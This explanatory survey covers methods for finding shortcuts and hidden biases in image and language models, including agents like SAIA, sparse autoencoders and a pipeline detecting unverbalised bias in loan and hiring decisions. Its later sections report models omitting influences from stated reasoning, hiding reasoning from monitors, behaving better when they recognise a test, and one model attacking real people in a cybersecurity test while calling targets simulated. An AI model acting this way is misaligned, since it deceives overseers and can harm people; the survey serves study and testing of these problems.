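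*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) applies a similar idea to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. Its tool, DeCaF, takes a failing simulation and looks for a small change to the inputs that would make it pass, without using heatmaps. It then replays the changed version in the simulator to check. In one example, a car's engine exceeded a limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. DeCaF lowered the throttle at two points in time and increased the braking at another, and the engine stayed below the limit.

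The tool is meant to produce only necessary changes, but the example seems to include unnecessary ones. Two of the three changes came more than 16 seconds into the run, too late to prevent a failure in the first 10 seconds. Undoing the changes one at a time would reveal this. The same check is useful for a fuzzer's failures, which may come after hundreds of small changes.

### When a failure points to a shortcut

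If changing a highlighted region makes a model fail, the model is sensitive to that region. This sensitivity can be appropriate. A digit classifier should rely on the strokes, and bending them far enough will make any classifier fail. The gaze detector's errors on barely visible pupils reflect missing evidence, not reliance on a spurious cue. Even an irrelevant feature can cause errors without being a shortcut. In two of HUDD's groups for head position, the faces showed white teeth, which were not visible in the training images. The teeth may have caused the errors, but the network could not have learned to associate them with a particular head position.

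Suppose XMutant changes a classifier's prediction for a positive film review. If the decisive edit replaced "superb" with "good", the classifier may just have responded to weaker praise. If it replaced "movie" with "film", the classifier is more likely to have learned a shortcut like the one Idahl and colleagues planted, because neither word expresses an opinion.

Before calling this a shortcut, a tester would need to undo all the other changes and check that replacing "movie" alone still lowers the probability of "positive". A validator would need to confirm that the edited review is still positive, and the tester would need to find a link between "movie" and positive reviews in the training data. The tester would then replace the word in new reviews and compare the effect with that of placebo edits, such as swapping other neutral words for synonyms. As with slices, new examples are necessary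 because the search selected the original ones for their failures.

The fuzzer also has to be able to change the cue. XMutant can bend the strokes of a digit, but it cannot add a mark in the corner of the image. To find a shortcut based on hospital tags, it would have to represent X-rays in a way that lets it add, move or remove the tag. The choice of seeds matters too, because the heatmap of an X-ray without a tag would direct the changes elsewhere. A tester could start with some tagged X-rays, or let the fuzzer make some changes without using the heatmap.

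## Automated experiments on image models

After a fuzzer finds failures, a person still has to work out why they happened and test that explanation on new inputs. An AI agent can do both. An agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that looks for the cues an image model relies on.

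### How SAIA works

SAIA starts with an image model and an object that the model should recognise, such as a suit. It has six actions:

- get the model's score for an image
- retrieve the images with the highest scores from a fixed dataset
- generate an image from a text description
- edit an image
- describe in words what several images have in common
- record images, scores and notes in a notebook

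The agent runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and combines these actions in short programs. For instance, it might change the colour of a suit in a photo and compare the scores before and after.

SAIA checks its first conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes 20 image descriptions, ten of the object with the suspected cue and ten without it. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures, and the model under test scores them. If the two average scores are too close together, SAIA examines the images that did not fit the conclusion and returns to testing. It stops after at most ten rounds, though most runs need only two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

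Li and colleagues show one run in which SAIA first concluded that a suit detector relied on corporate settings. But some office images scored low and some images from elsewhere scored high. SAIA then compared men and women in suits and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. In this second check, the example images with men scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the others scored between 0.17 and 0.27.

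### A benchmark with built-in reliance

To measure how often SAIA is right, the researchers needed planted shortcuts. They built 130 detectors with 18 kinds of reliance, covering colours, materials, settings, the state of an object (such as an open umbrella), and the age or gender of a person in the picture. They did not train these detectors on biased data. Each one combines two existing models with a fixed rule:

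1. An object detector called Grounding DINO looks for the object. If it finds none, the output is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
2. If it finds the object, a second model checks for the cue. For age and gender this is FairFace, a classifier of faces. For other cues it is SigLIP, which compares images with text.
3. If the cue is present, the output is Grounding DINO's score. If not, the rule lowers the score by an amount that depends on a parameter, α.

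The paper is inconsistent about α. It calls α a "multiplication factor" for the score but also says that higher values mean stronger reliance. If the rule multiplied the score by 0.9, a missing cue would cost only a tenth of it, which is weak reliance. The researchers' poster gives a formula that resolves this:

score without the cue = (1 − α) × Grounding DINO's score

A higher α therefore means stronger reliance. Most of the paper's appendix is consistent with this, since accuracy falls as α rises, although one line describes α = 1 as "no discount". The table shows the effect on an object that Grounding DINO scores at 0.80.

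| α | Output with the cue | Output without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Li and colleagues tested values of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.9, a bird detector that relies on beaches scores a picture of a bird in a forest about as low as a picture with no bird. Like many planted shortcuts, this is an extreme case.

### What the self-check adds

SAIA builds on an earlier agent, MAIA. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA could generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, while previous automated methods only labelled or visualised data in a single step. Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent that lacks the final check, the best of ten such agents, and a method that only describes the highest-scoring images.

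A description's predictiveness is the share of 20 generated images for which it correctly predicts the detector's behaviour. If it correctly predicts a high score for nine of ten images and a low score for seven of the other ten, its predictiveness is 80%. SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds, overtook all three alternatives and approached that of the correct descriptions. Because SAIA also beat the best of ten agents, its advantage does not come only from having more attempts.

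This measure closely resembles the check that SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so it may favour SAIA. In a more independent comparison, the language model GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the built-in rule. With α at 0.9, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, a modest gain over the 50% that no preference would give.

The self-check helped more when a detector needed two cues at once, such as a bench that had to be both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both cues in four of five such detectors, while the MAIA-style agent did so in none. When either cue was enough, SAIA found both cues in only one of five detectors and neither cue in three. Detectors that need only one cue are harder to test because removing one has no effect if the other is present. For example, a metal bench on a beach still gets a high score, so wood seems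 not to matter.

Giving an agent more autonomy does not always improve its explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent to explain what individual components of language models do. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, yet its explanations matched published ones about as well as those from a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The agent's language model also seemed to have memorised some published findings and could guess others from superficial hints. SAIA's benchmark was new, which makes memorisation less likely, but an agent can still guess a common stereotype. SAIA's descriptions were in fact less predictive for detectors with unusual biases, such as one that responded more strongly to ties worn by women.

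### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, two widely used models whose shortcuts they did not know. They used CLIP as a recogniser by measuring how well an image matched a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 is an object detector that was trained for self-driving cars. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians and favours bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

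The researchers then checked the findings on real photos that had or lacked the cue. The table gives average scores with and without it.

| Model and target | Generated images, with / without | Real photos, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
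| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences have the same direction in real photos as in generated images, but those for CLIP are smaller. The gap for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. It is also debatable whether relying on the surroundings is a shortcut, since little else in a photo shows that a person is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave that judgment to the model's users.

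The pedestrian result is much larger, but the photos may differ in more than the presence of a crosswalk. People on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. SAIA's full description also mentioned people walking side-on, which could matter more than the crosswalk. To isolate the crosswalk's effect, a tester could paint out the stripes in photos of people on crosswalks and compare the result with a placebo edit elsewhere on the road.

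### Reading suspicions from inside the model

SAIA uses only a model's scores, but other methods look for suspicious concepts in the model's internal structure. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did this for vision transformers, a common type of image model that splits a picture into patches and processes them in a series of layers. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the model's calculations with a dictionary of 6,144 features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can work out what a feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most.

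The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another, without any images. But features that have nothing to do with each other, and are rarely active together, can also have large weights between them. The researchers therefore adjust each weight:

adjusted weight = how often both features are active × original weight

The result is a map of connected concepts, called a concept circuit. The search for a class's shortcuts starts from the feature that most influences the class's score. It then looks for concepts that strongly influence this feature but rarely occur in images of the class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, this search found graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds.

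The search treats a strong concept that often occurs with the class as proper evidence. It would therefore miss a hospital tag that appears on 95% of diseased X-rays, unless the tester also used X-rays from hospitals without tags. Chen, Li and Peng reduce this problem by combining photos from three datasets. The search can also make the opposite error, because a large weight between features that rarely occur together may be meaningless, as the researchers warn.

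Two experiments test whether the circuits reflect what the models do. In the first, the researchers took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the activity of each class's ten most important concepts with its average value. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, but was 66% when they did the same to random concepts. This confirms that the important concepts matter, but it doesn't show that any of them are spurious.

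The second experiment used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background correlates with the type of bird. The researchers removed features that appeared in the circuits for only one kind of background. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, and accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 98% to 95%. The removed features evidently carried information about the background. However, the researchers had to sort the images by background first, so the experiment did not test whether the method can find an unknown cue. The only support for the graffiti and bird-feeder cues is that an earlier study had found them too. Editing feeders out of hummingbird photos would be a more direct test.

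Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the model's errors instead. For each misclassified image, they calculate a small change in the model's internal activity that would make the correct answer more likely, and see which concepts it switches on or off. Suppose the model misses a waterbird in front of a forest. If the correction adds "sea" to the internal activity, the model was probably missing its usual cue, since the bird itself is in the picture. Each concept gets a score:

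bias score = ½ × (share of missed images where the correction adds the concept + share of false detections where it removes the concept)

If the correction adds "sea" to 80% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is 0.7. The researchers flag concepts that score above 0.55. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts matched the background well, and suppressing the top-ranked ones raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy on the worst group rose by up to 10.4 points, but the concepts only partly matched gender. Like slice discovery, the method needs misclassified images.

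Language models can help sort such concepts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts in detecting a collapsed lung, where chest drains are a known shortcut. The method selects the 120 internal features that best separate X-rays with and without the disease, and a language model rates how spurious each one is. The language model has no labels showing which patients have a drain. In one version, the prompt refers only to cues that are not themselves evidence of the disease, without mentioning tubes.

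*Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to lists of visual attributes. A model of images and text separates an object's own features from things that appear near it, and a second model ranks those nearby things by their influence on predictions. Fewer than 7% of the attributes in existing lists were spurious, but some of these were very influential, such as "sea" and "lake" for fireboats. *SPELUNKA* (2026) automates the search for unexpected associations in models of images and text by combining image captions with a language model.

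A plausible name for an internal feature is weak evidence. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard measures of how interpretable such features are do not correlate with each other. Agents also have trouble choosing the right feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had ten agent set-ups search more than 131,000 features of a language model for given concepts. They came close to experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but were far behind at finding features that change the model's output, which is the ability needed to confirm a shortcut.

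### Unintended cues in generated images

An agent that makes its own test images is limited by its image generator. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, the agent cannot discover this from images that all show men. The same problem arises when all the reference data for an attribution contain the cue the model relies on.

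To test how much this matters, the researchers made the generator draw men in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images for which SAIA had requested "a person". SAIA found the detector's reliance on men every time, but needed more rounds when most of the images showed men. In another test, they replaced half of its image requests with blank ones. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases and ignored the images or changed its approach, for example by editing a real photo.

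These faults were fairly easy to see, but it is harder to notice when a generator changes two related things at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast methods change a person's gender along with their hair colour. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes images that can expose a diagnostic model's shortcuts even without an unbiased test set. But the method can control only factors recorded in the data and assumes that no unrecorded factor interferes, so an unrecorded hospital tag could change along with the disease.

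*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) introduces MD-Peel, a newer automated loop that includes a placebo. MD-Peel compares the images a model classifies most confidently with those it gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. It turns the differences into suspected cues, then adds or removes each cue. The placebo is the same kind of edit, so a change of background is compared with a swap to another background of the same type. Without the placebo, almost any large edit could look important, because the images MD-Peel selects have extreme scores that are easy to shift.

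Generating the edits remains difficult. When MD-Peel could choose from the exact edits built into the benchmarks, the retrained classifiers on Waterbirds and UrbanCars outperformed methods that use labels for the cues. With fully generated edits, they beat ordinarily trained classifiers on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

A validator can reject bad edits, but some will get through. Suppose a share f of the accepted edits change the model's prediction, and a share e of them changed the correct label by mistake. The share of valid edits that change the prediction must then lie between

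(f − e) / (1 − e) and f / (1 − e)

If f is 20% and e is 5%, the true figure is between 15.8% and 21.1%. Alavi estimates e by checking a random sample of accepted edits and uses the upper limit to bound how much a model could react. To show that a shortcut exists, a tester needs the lower limit, which assumes that every bad edit changed the prediction.

### Looking for counterexamples

Agents may also choose tests that are unlikely to prove them wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 learns little, because these fit both the guess and the hidden rule. Trying 1, 5, 20 would show that the guess is too narrow.

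In the new version, the starting numbers fit at least four plausible rules, and a language model alternates between guessing the rule and testing three new numbers, up to 45 times. The researchers counted the tests that contradicted the model's current guess and those that agreed with it. They evaluated eight language models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of eleven set-ups. Agreeing tests were more common in all eleven, and the ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

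Two prompts encouraged the models to look for counterexamples. With "Think in opposites", the models were told to pick a property of the last three numbers and reverse it. With "Dual goal", they were asked for two rules, one for numbers that fit and one for numbers that don't. The table shows how often, on average, the models found the hidden rule.

| Prompt | Six set-ups with reasoning | Five set-ups without reasoning |
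|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% |

The paper's main reported improvement, from 42% to 56%, is an average over the two prompts that includes only the set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, one prompt helped a little and the other made results worse. A model's success also depends on more than contradicting tests. Qwen3-32B found the rule more often with its reasoning mode on (41%, compared with 33%), even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

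Testing images that fit a guess can still show that the guess is too broad. SAIA once concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. Its own images of teddy bears in such settings disproved this, because those without people scored only moderately, while bears with children scored highest. Showing that a guess is too narrow requires images that don't fit it. If a detector relies on wood but the guess is wooden park benches, every wooden park bench will seem to confirm the guess. Wooden benches indoors should score low if the guess is right, so a high score would reveal the mistake.

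SAIA's final check includes ten images without the suspected cue, so it always makes some tests of this second kind. The agent is not required to do so in its earlier experiments, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its language model may introduce confirmation bias. The "think in opposites" prompt would be easy to add to such an agent. It also helped reasoning models in a second game, where they had to work out which objects switch on a machine, but Jhaveri and colleagues did not test it on experiments with image models.

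## Testing the reasons language models give

A language model's stated reasoning is often step-by-step text called a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% rely on them to show how a model works or that the model is safe. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

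Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning explains an answer only if the answer depends on the stated steps and those steps include everything important. If a model diagnosed a patient from a hospital tag but wrote only about the lungs, its reasoning would meet neither condition, however sensible it sounded.

### Biased prompts and hints

Early experiments planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues (2023, summarised by Barez and colleagues) reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

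Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added a more obvious cue, such as the statement "the answer is C". Models usually gave the suggested answer, even on questions where they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

The steps a model writes can be false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and picked an intermediate value that would give 4.

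Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint experiments can overstate how unfaithful a model's stated reasoning is. Reasoning that omits a hint may still describe other steps the model used. Planted hints are also artificial, and they show only that a model can omit a cue, not which cues it omits in a real task such as assessing a loan application.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

By late 2026, models could do much more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

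A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

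OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to better base models (models before later training). The researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

Assessing a loan application probably takes far less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a tester cannot assume that a current model needs its written steps to reach a decision. It is more reliable to identify what influences the decision from the model's behaviour, then check whether the model's stated reasons mention those influences.

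### Comparing reasons with behaviour

Arcuschin and colleagues automated this comparison in their tests of hiring, loan and admissions decisions. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs and suggests cues that might sway a biased person, with instructions for adding and removing each cue.
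2. The model under test decides on unedited inputs and gives its reasons. If more than 30% of the responses cite a cue as a reason, the pipeline drops that cue.
3. The model under test decides on two versions of each input, one with the cue emphasised and one with it removed.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasons cite the cue. The pipeline drops the cue if the citation rate is above 30%.
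5. McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction, using 766 to 2,500 inputs per cue.

Repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it. The model has to use it to justify the decision.

The researchers call a cue that survives all five steps an unverbalised bias. The flips show that the cue influenced decisions, and the low citation rate shows that the model's stated reasons usually did not mention it.

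The pipeline can exclude even a strong influence if it appears in the model's stated reasons. In one hiring test, an address in the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points compared with an address in a distant country, but the pipeline dropped location because every response cited it.

Models can cite a cue that affects their decisions in one task and omit it in another, so checking their reasons in one task is weak evidence about another. In a hiring test, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79% of responses cited it. In the loan task, it raised the approval rate of Google's Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points, but the model cited it in only 1.0% of the responses where the decision flipped.

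### Results for seven models

The table shows how many unverbalised biases the pipeline found. Some are different versions of the same cue, so the counts are higher than the number of separate influences. "Race" includes ethnicity.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 (race) | 4 (gender, English, formal tone) | 2 (race) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 (gender) | 2 (English, formal tone) | 2 (race) |
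| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 (gender) | 3 (gender, English) | 1 (gender) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 (gender, race) | 2 (gender) | 4 (gender, race) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 (race) | 1 (gender) | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 6 (gender, race, Spanish) | 3 (gender, race) | 1 (gender) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 (gender, race) | 3 (race, religion) | 1 (race) |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave applicants from minority religions a 3.7-point advantage in its loan decisions, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

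Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model (6.0 points), but the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of such responses. One application came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. In its reasons, the model treated this income as a possible sign of fraud when the applicant was white but called it strong when the applicant was African American.

A single such pair proves little. The models' answers are partly random, so some decisions would have differed even without an edit, and a model will usually write reasons that fit whichever decision it reaches. The evidence comes from the imbalance over many pairs.

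Grok's low numbers do not show that it was less biased. It discussed one cue, about race in admissions, in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers conclude that Grok has the same bias and is more open about it. However, the pipeline dropped this cue at the second step, before making any paired versions for Grok, so the experiment did not measure whether race affected Grok's decisions.

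Training a model to reason at length did not clearly make it more likely to acknowledge what influenced its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chua and Evans, in which reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time and other models only 7%. In their own comparison, however, QwQ-32B and a model built on the same base without the reasoning training each had three unverbalised biases in the loan task. Models may be more likely to acknowledge an obvious hint than an influence they picked up in training.

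The researchers checked the pipeline by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants. In half of the 80 tests the model had to hide the preference, and in the other half it had to state it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly dropped all 40 stated ones. These tests were easy because the researchers told the model to always approve one group and always reject the other.

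The pipeline can also miss a bias by chance. In five runs on the same model and loan data, it found a gender bias every time but found a bias towards minority applicants only twice. A cue missing from the table may therefore still influence the model.

### Small effects

The 52 reported effects range from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and average 3.4. An effect of 3.4 points means 34 more approvals per 1,000 applications, which matters if a bank processes many thousands, though the cue leaves most decisions unchanged.

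Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because strict statistical tests remove borderline findings. This makes the number of biases they found a lower bound, but not the effect sizes, because estimates that pass a test tend to be too high when only large ones can pass. The researchers' repetitions fit this concern. When they generated new edits three times, they measured effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points for a gender cue, and 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points for Spanish fluency.

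Only 35 of the 52 effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems odd for results that passed much stricter tests. The likely reason is that the researchers used a formula for two separate groups, although both versions came from the same applications. For religion, their interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a calculation based on the flips gives roughly 2.2 to 5.2.

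### The 30% threshold

The threshold is arbitrary, but moving it slightly would change little. Only 8.2% of the citation rates for flipped decisions fell between 20% and 40%, and more than half were above 50%.

A bigger problem is that the rate includes flips that happened by chance, where the model had no influence to disclose. In the religion test, about 220 flips favoured minority applicants and about 130 went against them. If chance flips were evenly divided and religion only ever helped minority applicants, about 260 of the 350 flips were due to chance and about 90 to religion.

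By the paper's definition, a flip counts as disclosed if either of the two responses cites the cue. A rate of 12.4% is about 43 of the 350 flips. If all 43 were among the 90 flips that religion caused, the model disclosed religion's influence in almost half of those cases. If the model had cited religion in all 90 and in no others, the rate would still have been only about 26%, below the 30% threshold.

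The result for ethnicity is much clearer. The published figures imply about 150 flips, roughly 90 more than chance would produce, and the model cited ethnicity in only two or three of them. A tester should therefore compare the number of citations with the surplus of flips in one direction, not with all flips.

The citation rates also depend on the language model that checks the reasons. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 84 of 100 samples. It more often reported a citation that wasn't there than missed a real one, so its mistakes mainly cause the pipeline to drop real omissions. It is also unclear what counts as a citation. The paper's definition includes reasons that mention a cue only to dismiss it as irrelevant, but its discussion of Grok treats counting such remarks as a mistake by the checker.

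### Imperfect edits and the meaning of "bias"

A cue passes the pipeline's quality check if at least 75% of a sample of its paired versions differ in little besides the cue, so up to a quarter of the pairs may differ in another important way. In one test of formal language, the casual version requested money for a nice vacation, while the formal version mentioned a vacation with the applicant's family, which might make the loan seem more reasonable. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 points higher for formal applications, but tone may not be the only reason.

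Some cues are impossible to isolate. The check rejected edits to the length of a CV because shortening it also removed achievements. It also rejected a test of school prestige that replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower degree from a community college.

The pipeline does not use placebo edits, such as the matched paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used, so its results don't separate a cue's effect from the effect of the rewriting. In the repeated hiring tests, four cues that had counted as unverbalised biases raised acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, while five cues that had not, including office software skills and a professional email address, raised it by 2.0. Some of these five are reasonable qualifications, but rewriting might also have made the emphasised versions more appealing in general.

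A follow-up test can help show why an edit affects a model's decisions. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, which could reflect a preference for languages or an association with ethnicity. The researchers compared four languages on four other models, using 200 applications each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points and Mandarin by 0 to 5.5, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the follow-up did not include QwQ-32B.

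Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For example, good English may be a legitimate requirement for some jobs, even if a model does not mention it. The pipeline also does not establish that a cue is a shortcut, meaning a spurious correlation, because it does not compare the decisions with correct ones. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether a cue's influence is acceptable.

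### Finding suspicions with sparse autoencoders

The pipeline can test only cues that a language model generates when given the inputs. Sparse autoencoders are another source of cues to test because they extract patterns from a model's internal activity. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* how sparse autoencoders work and argue for using them this way.

A model's internal activity on a piece of text is a long list of numbers, x. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated ideas. An autoencoder first converts x into another list, z, and then tries to reconstruct x from z. In a sparse autoencoder, z can be longer than x, but only a few of its entries can be active at a time. One version learns by minimising

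loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. A single text contains only a few of the ideas found in a large collection, so this constraint often leads each entry, called a feature, to represent one idea.

A language model can name a feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that do not. In one published example, a feature responded to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in several languages. To check a name, a language model marks which texts fit the name, and a program compares these marks with the feature's activity.

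For a loan model, a tester could record which features are active in thousands of applications and look for features that predict approval. Suppose one of these features responds to volunteer work. Applicants who volunteer might also have higher incomes, so the feature could predict approval without influencing it. The tester would add or remove volunteer work in otherwise identical applications to see whether the decision changes, then check whether the model's reasons mention it.

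Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders often do badly when the concept is known in advance. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did no better than classifiers that used the original internal activity. In another, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using sparse autoencoders. This is unsurprising because the reconstruction loses some of the information in x.

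They argue that simple methods need someone to name the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder can produce a list of candidates. They cite successes such as finding concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline. A tester who already suspects that religion matters can check more directly by editing the applications. The autoencoder's features are more useful when the tester doesn't know what to look for.

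It is hard to tell which sparse autoencoder gives the best candidates. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concludes that researchers should stop using two of them. One of these, Spurious Correlation Removal, is the measure most relevant to shortcuts. It takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, switches off the features most closely associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

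When Chanin repeated this measurement on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, the scores varied so much that only differences of at least 0.031 were reliable, and the average score was only 0.174. The version that switches off 500 features gave lower scores as training progressed, as though an untrained autoencoder were better. On artificial data with known features, scores based on switching off many features were higher for worse autoencoders.

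The most reliable measure in the audit tests how well a few features identify known concepts, but even this measure had trouble distinguishing similar autoencoders. Another measure scores how well language models name features. Chanin could not check it against known answers because the artificial data contained no text. The features may still be useful for finding cues, but these results mean that a high benchmark score is little reason to trust a named feature before testing it with edits.

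### When a model recognises a test

Even well-made edits can mislead if the model behaves differently during a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them. A model's ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, may appear in its written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test in a way that affected a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how these choices changed,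 so readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look better or worse.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), measured such a change by adding a sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The writer calls the work very tentative. The sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well, so a comparison with an unrelated sentence would be useful.

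A model's explanation that it recognised a test can also be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

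If both versions of a paired loan application look artificial, the model might recognize the test and suppress a bias in both, so the test would miss it. If only one looks artificial, perhaps because it states the applicant's ethnicity where real applications rarely would, recognizing the test could itself create a difference between the model's decisions. Testers can reduce this problem by starting with real applications and placing the ethnicity cue where it would normally appear, for example in a name.

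Testers can also repeat the comparison with a sentence saying that the applications are part of a test. If this changes the gap between the paired versions, the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested, and the original result may not hold in ordinary use. Searching the written reasoning for mentions of a test is not enough, because the reasoning can omit that the model recognised the test, just as it can omit an applicant's religion.

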